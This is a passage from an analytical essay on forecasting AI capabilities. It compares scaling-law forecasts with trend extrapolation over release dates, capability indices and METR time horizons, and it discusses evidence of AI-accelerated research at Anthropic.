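operations. Dividing by C gives the efficiency factor, which grows as C^(α₂/α₁ − 1). If the exponents are equal, the factor is the same at every scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a new architecture is 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. An exponent only 11% steeper is enough to produce that difference.

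A forecaster therefore can't assume that the factor measured at one scale holds at another. In Davidson's example of the two yearly models, the newer recipe gives a factor of 3.3 at the new model's scale but 2.5 at the old model's scale, which was three times smaller. If compute growth slows, measured algorithmic progress should also slow a little. Some of the better methods help only when there is more compute, so the division into "more compute" and "better methods" is partly arbitrary.

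### Small models trained for longer

Overtraining means training a small model on extra text so that it needs less compute to run than other models of similar ability. It makes raw compute overstate a model's strength, which is the opposite of the effect of better algorithms. The effect is small if the overtraining is moderate. With a training budget of 10²⁵ operations, a model has about 290 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter and about 91 billion at 200. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the smaller model's loss is only 0.009 nats higher. A compute-optimal model could reach that loss with about 60% of the training compute, so the developer uses the other 40% to get a model that needs about a third as much compute to run as the 290-billion-parameter one.

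The correction is easy but can only be made when the token count is public, as it is for Meta's models. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining existing models, so an early version may be close to compute-optimal and a later one heavily overtrained. If so, a series of releases would not lie on a single compute curve, even if the underlying recipe stayed the same.

### Reinforcement learning

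Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own, and their shape is different. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves, R₀ is that share at the start, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. For example, a hypothetical model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60% and a B of 1, and reaches the halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours. It scores 33% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 45% after 10,000 and 57% after 100,000. Another tenfold increase would add less than 3 points.

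Khatri and colleagues found that some choices of method raise the performance ceiling, while others only change how quickly a model approaches it. With a stable recipe, they could predict the later part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its first half. This is encouraging for a laboratory in the middle of a run, but it extends the curve by only a factor of two, and the evaluation problems came from the same source as the training problems. In their experiments, a larger base model also reached a higher ceiling, which gives some support to Pachocki's view that pretraining limits what post-training can do.

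An outside forecaster cannot use the curve to predict o3 from o1, because A depends on the recipe and the base model, and the developers publish neither the recipe nor the compute. The gains are also uneven across tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers began relying more on reinforcement learning. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of programming tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

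### Compute spent on answering

Training compute also does not include the computation that a reasoning model performs for each answer. OpenAI's 2024 article *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a selective American mathematics examination and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each problem. These two models have equal pretraining losses. o1's score rose to 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, and to 93% when it made 1,000 attempts and a separate program chose among them.

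A single trained model's score can vary by 19 points depending on how much computation the evaluator allows. The returns diminish quickly, at least for this method, since the first 9 points took 64 times the computation. A forecast of a model's score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much computation the model can use to answer. We can't separate the effects of answering-time compute and reinforcement learning by comparing GPT-4o with o1, because o1 had more of both. Epoch AI's data has the same problem, because the two changes arrived within a few months of each other.

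If recent progress came mainly from spending more per answer, it would slow once the cost became prohibitive. *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, published by Redwood Research, disputes that premise. A reader commenting on the article suggests checking this by comparing the doubling time of the cost of running models on METR's test tasks with the doubling time of the length of tasks they can complete.

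### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on premise 3 comes from an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It says METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and that they attributed most of it to AI systems helping with the research.

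This finding is about the change in speed. Training compute could have kept growing at its old rate and contributing as much as before, but its share of progress would still have fallen. Suppose the earlier rate of progress was 1 and growing compute contributed 0.8 of it. If that contribution has not increased while the total rate has risen to 1.9, compute's share is now 42%. For compute still to account for more than half, it would have had to supply over 95% of the earlier progress. That threshold is 75% at the bottom of METR's interval, and at the top no earlier share would be enough. Mertens and colleagues attributed 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, though their figure covers an earlier period and several developers. Even with their estimate, premise 3 probably no longer holds for Anthropic.

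The evidence has weaknesses. Much of the acceleration appears in models that Anthropic has not released. Someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its earlier pace, as thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take the finding about training compute largely on METR's word. McCandlish's later disclosure is consistent with the finding, but it comes from Anthropic itself.

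Compute may still matter by another route. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, distinguishes the compute in a final training run from the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli borrows a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, a 1.9-fold increase in the rate of progress would need 3.2 times as much research labour if the compute for experiments stayed fixed. If that compute grew in step with labour, 1.9 times as much of each would be enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more compute, and that AI's share of the acceleration then drops from METR's 80% to less than half. The argument rests on Anthropic's incentives. If it is right, spending on compute still drives progress, but it does so by improving the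 training recipe, which the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws hold fixed.

### Whether a corrected law is still a baseline

A forecaster could add all the missing terms. In the notation of the earlier formula for capability, the result would look something like

θ = k × ln C + g × t − w + R + s × ln T.

Here C is training compute, t is time, g is the yearly gain from better methods, w is the penalty for overtraining, and R is the gain from reinforcement learning. T is the compute spent on each answer, and s is the effect of that compute. R would need its own S-curve with three constants. The formula also treats the terms as independent, but the results on scale-dependent algorithms and on larger base models both contradict this.

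The longer formula is a reasonable description of what drives capability, but it isn't a simple baseline. The baseline was meant to be something anyone could calculate from public figures and a fitted line. Leading developers publish almost none of the longer formula's inputs, so the forecaster would have to guess them, and small differences between guesses matter. For example, over two years, algorithmic progress of 2.8 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 8, while progress of 6 times a year multiplies it by 36. At the average slope that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, the higher rate alone raises a forecast from 50% to about 63%.

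Keeping only the first two terms gives the effective-compute version, which is still simple. While compute grows at a steady rate r, this version reduces to a straight line through capability scores plotted against date, with a slope of kr + g. A forecaster can fit that line without knowing any model's loss or compute. The scaling law adds information only when r is about to change, for instance because chips run short or developers agree to delay their largest runs. The forecast then depends on how well k and g can be estimated separately.

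## How the scaling forecast compares with extrapolating trends over time

The fourth premise is that forecasters know how fast training compute is growing, which lets them put dates on a scaling forecast. In the main rival method, forecasters plot the best scores so far against release dates instead of compute, and extend the line. For leading models, this has worked at least as well as forecasting from compute, and it needs only public information. But it did not predict the acceleration that began in 2024, and neither method could have predicted the ARC-AGI-3 results in 2026.

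### How fast training compute grows

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is a factor of 4 to 6 per year. Epoch AI recommended an older estimate, a factor of 4 to 5 per year, as the starting point for predicting future growth. Pimpale and colleagues cited a 2022 estimate of one doubling every nine months, or a factor of 2.5 per year.

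If compute grows g times a year, the number of years it takes to grow M times is

t = ln M / ln g.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The table shows when a run 20 times as large, at 10²⁸ operations, would happen at different growth rates.

| Growth a year | Doubling time (months) | Wait for a twentyfold increase (months) | Date |
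|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 | 33 | March 2028 |
| 4 times | 6.0 | 26 | September 2027 |
| 5 times | 5.2 | 22 | May 2027 |
| 6 times | 4.6 | 20 | March 2027 |

Threefold annual growth instead of fivefold delays the run by about ten months. The wait is 46% longer whatever the target, which means a delay of two years for a thousandfold increase.

A slowdown towards 3 times a year is quite possible. Part of past growth came from training runs getting longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. If duration stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in compute would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year. That would still outpace the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which is growing 2.5 times a year. The largest run would therefore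 need a rising share of new chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

The starting point, Grok 4's compute, is also uncertain. Epoch AI had to guess how much compute xAI used for reinforcement learning, somewhere between 10% and 100% of the pretraining compute. If the starting point is off by a factor of two, every date in the table moves by one doubling time.

These errors matter less for forecast scores than for forecast dates. After two years, growth of 5 times a year gives 2.8 times as much compute as growth of 3 times a year. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the extra compute lowers the loss by only about 0.005 nats at this scale. At the average slope that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, it raises a score of 50% to about 59%. Premise 4 is therefore reasonably safe for a year or two, at least for the largest runs.

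But the largest training run does not necessarily produce the best model. If training compute grows 5 times a year from Grok 4, the largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than a fiftieth of that, and some of them advanced the frontier. A forecaster could therefore predict the growth of compute correctly and still use the wrong compute figure for the model being forecast.

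### Forecasting from the release date

A model's release date can stand in for both its compute and its training recipe. Pimpale and colleagues tested how well it does so by comparing six forecasting methods. Two fit an S-curve directly from scaled compute or release date to a benchmark score. The other four use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability from compute or date, then an S-curve to convert that ability into a score. This measure is either the leading component of a model's other benchmark scores or its Elo rating in Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers.

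The backtest split 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. Errors counted only for frontier models, meaning those that scored at least as high as every earlier model or, when compute was the input, every model with less compute. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points over six benchmarks.

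| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through leading component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better than compute in both two-step comparisons, and the direct methods were nearly tied. But across all 38 models, compute was the better single predictor. Developers keep releasing small, cheap models, so a recent release date is weak evidence of an arbitrary model's capability, though much stronger evidence for a model that sets a record.

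This is only modest evidence for using dates. There are few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months. The 19.7-point error is so far from the others that it may be largely due to chance. The comparison also leaves out a forecast of "no change", so it can't show how much any method improves on the simplest forecast.

### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast future scores on three tests of AI agents: SWE-bench Verified for software, Cybench for cybersecurity and RE-Bench for machine-learning research, where a score of 1 matches human experts. They used release date to predict Elo rating, then Elo rating to predict the test scores. This method came second in the backtest, but its inputs were public for nearly all leading models.

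They made separate forecasts for a simple agent that had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and for the best publicly known agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one.

| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 | Expected date of a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
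| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are for the best agents.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, among the highest at the time, so the forecast of 87% was about 6 points too high. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, the same model scored about 74% with a minimal agent that could only run shell commands. That agent was not identical to the one in the study, but the forecast of 54% was clearly much too low.

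The errors went in opposite directions because the gap between simple and elaborate agents had shrunk from 29 points to about 7. Developers had probably trained the models to do much of what elaborate software used to do for them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they didn't account for reasoning models, and the forecast for simple agents did turn out to be too cautious.

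The Cybench forecast is harder to judge. Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, but it allowed ten attempts at each task, so the figure can't be compared directly with the forecast of 66%. The RE-Bench forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong because its interval spans nearly eight years.

### The trend in the capability index

Forecasters can use the Epoch Capabilities Index to extrapolate general progress without choosing a single test. Epoch AI fits straight lines to the scores of models that set a record on release. Among models without special training in reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the record rose by about 6 points a year. Among reasoning models, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

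Extending the earlier line to 9 June 2026 gives an index score of about 144. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5, about 19 points higher. A forecaster in June 2024 might have done even worse, because the record had risen by less than 4 points in the 15 months since GPT-4.

In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to 17 record-setting models released up to December 2025. The best fit bends on 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The 90% interval for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Those models could still be the cause, because forcing the two lines to meet would tend to place the bend too early if reasoning training brought a sudden jump. The analysis didn't test whether a smooth upward curve fits better than two lines.

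In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight shapes, including smooth curves, to the data up to a series of cutoff dates and measured how well each predicted the following six months. Separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best predictions overall on the three measures that had accelerated. Several upward curves also did well on individual measures, so the growth rate remains uncertain. Nobody could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models in early 2024, because none had come out. The comparison therefore shows which curve best describes the acceleration, but not that a forecaster could have predicted it.

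The newer line has a short track record. By 1 September 2026, it had reached about 165, while Claude Fable 5 still held the record at 162.5, which is within the 90% prediction interval. For 3 December, the line gives 168.8, with an interval of 165.2 to 175.0.

### The trend in time horizons

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. Most are software, machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks that a program can mark automatically. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

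P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a).

Here t is the time a task takes a person, a is the steepness and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. With a horizon of two hours and a steepness of 1, a model would complete a third of four-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human working time, and models usually finish the same tasks several times faster.

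METR (2026) reports that the frontier horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, at each rate.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time (days) | Growth a year | Horizon of 160 hours |
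|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 | 6.9 times | August 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 | 17 times | February 2027 |

Changing only the starting year moves the forecast date by 17 months, more than changing the growth rate from 3 to 5 times a year did in the compute example. A longer history makes the slope less sensitive to any one model, but it is misleading if the pace has changed. Epoch AI finds such a change here too, with growth about 40% faster from October 2024.

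Even a trend fitted to recent data can go out of date quickly. Researchers used results from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast time horizons for models that answer without chain-of-thought reasoning. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, their median forecast was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, they estimated that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Pretraining loss might have given some warning, because performance without written reasoning should depend heavily on the base model, and OpenAI's losses had been falling about seven times as fast as before since February. But OpenAI did not publish those losses until November.

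### Objections to the trend lines

The units used to measure capability are partly arbitrary. Under Epoch AI's formula, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Another S-shaped formula could keep the models in the same order but space them differently. A trend that is straight on one scale can also curve upwards on another. In METR's data, the time horizon grows exponentially, while its logarithm rises roughly in a straight line. Whether progress is "accelerating" therefore depends partly on whether capability is taken to be the time horizon or its logarithm.

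Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that even the logarithm of human completion time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty hardly changes as human time goes from 2 minutes to 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Leading models thus passed through the 2-to-30-minute range at about the time the trend appeared to speed up, and part of that acceleration may come from the choice of tasks.

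Measurements are noisiest for the strongest models, which matter most to a forecast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might change the result to something like 8 or 20 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

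Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. In its January update, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. Revising the task set also cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

The trend's slope seems more reliable than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 131 days, that would move the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by about five months.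 The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger programmers tended to attempt the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

The choice of tests can also create a misleading trend. A benchmark is most useful when some models pass a task and others fail, so designers tend to test skills that models are just beginning to acquire. In recent years many of these skills have been in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that the three measures showing acceleration are concentrated in those fields, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

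METR's latest update gives some support to this concern. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

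Evidence from everyday work supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of real tasks models could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's time-horizon chart imply. Five months of data from one company are too little to establish a long-term rate, but they suggest that a correct forecast of the time horizon can still overstate progress in ordinary work.

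### ARC-AGI-3 and SWE-bench Verified

ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

A rough calculation suggests that the usual methods would have forecast much too low a score. Suppose the score in March was exactly 1%. If compute grows 5 times a year, it grows about 2.9 times in eight months, which raises the score to 1.4% at the average slope for MMLU-Pro. The index trend adds 9.3 points of capability over the same period, which raises the score to only 7%, even with the steep slope that Epoch AI estimated for the original ARC-AGI. For the score to reach 70.3%, the index would have had to rise by 26 points, which is nearly two years' progress at the recent rate.

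These slopes come from other benchmarks, and nobody could have estimated the right slope for this one from scores so close to zero. Extending the trend in the scores would have been no better, because they had not been rising. OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as calling the earlier GPT-6 Astra "a meaningful step change" in handling new environments. The result also depends on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so a forecast that didn't specify the setup could be wrong by 30 points for that reason alone.

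SWE-bench Verified has the opposite problem. Its scores rose for long enough to fit a curve, but in February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores without making them better programmers. Many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which lowers the highest score a model can reach by solving the problems. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that the best agents would reach 90% in March 2026, a month after OpenAI's announcement. That forecast was too high, perhaps partly because it assumed a ceiling of 100%.

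MMLU scores had already levelled off near their maximum. Lee gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. A straight line through those two points would have passed 100% by early 2024, but GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't been trained on the answers can't score much above 93%. Forecasters can use an S-curve that levels off below 100%, but they have to know the maximum achievable score. A capability index avoids this problem by adding harder benchmarks, but its trend then depends on which benchmarks its designers choose.

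### Choosing a baseline

For forecasting the general ability of the best model over the next six to twelve months, a line fitted to recent index scores is a better baseline than the scaling forecast. It uses public data and includes every source of progress. The prediction interval should be wider than the scatter around the line suggests, because the pace of progress could change again, as it did in 2024. For the length of software tasks that models can complete, the better baseline is the time-horizon trend, with separate forecasts for the long-run and recent doubling times.

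For a single benchmark, a forecaster can extrapolate the index and convert the result to a score if leading models already score well above the floor and below the ceiling. When scores are as low as they were on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no current baseline gives a useful date for reaching a high score, and the low scores are weak evidence that this date is far away.

The scaling forecast is the right baseline for a laboratory predicting the loss of its next run. It is also useful when compute growth is about to change, which may happen around 2027 if training runs stop getting longer.
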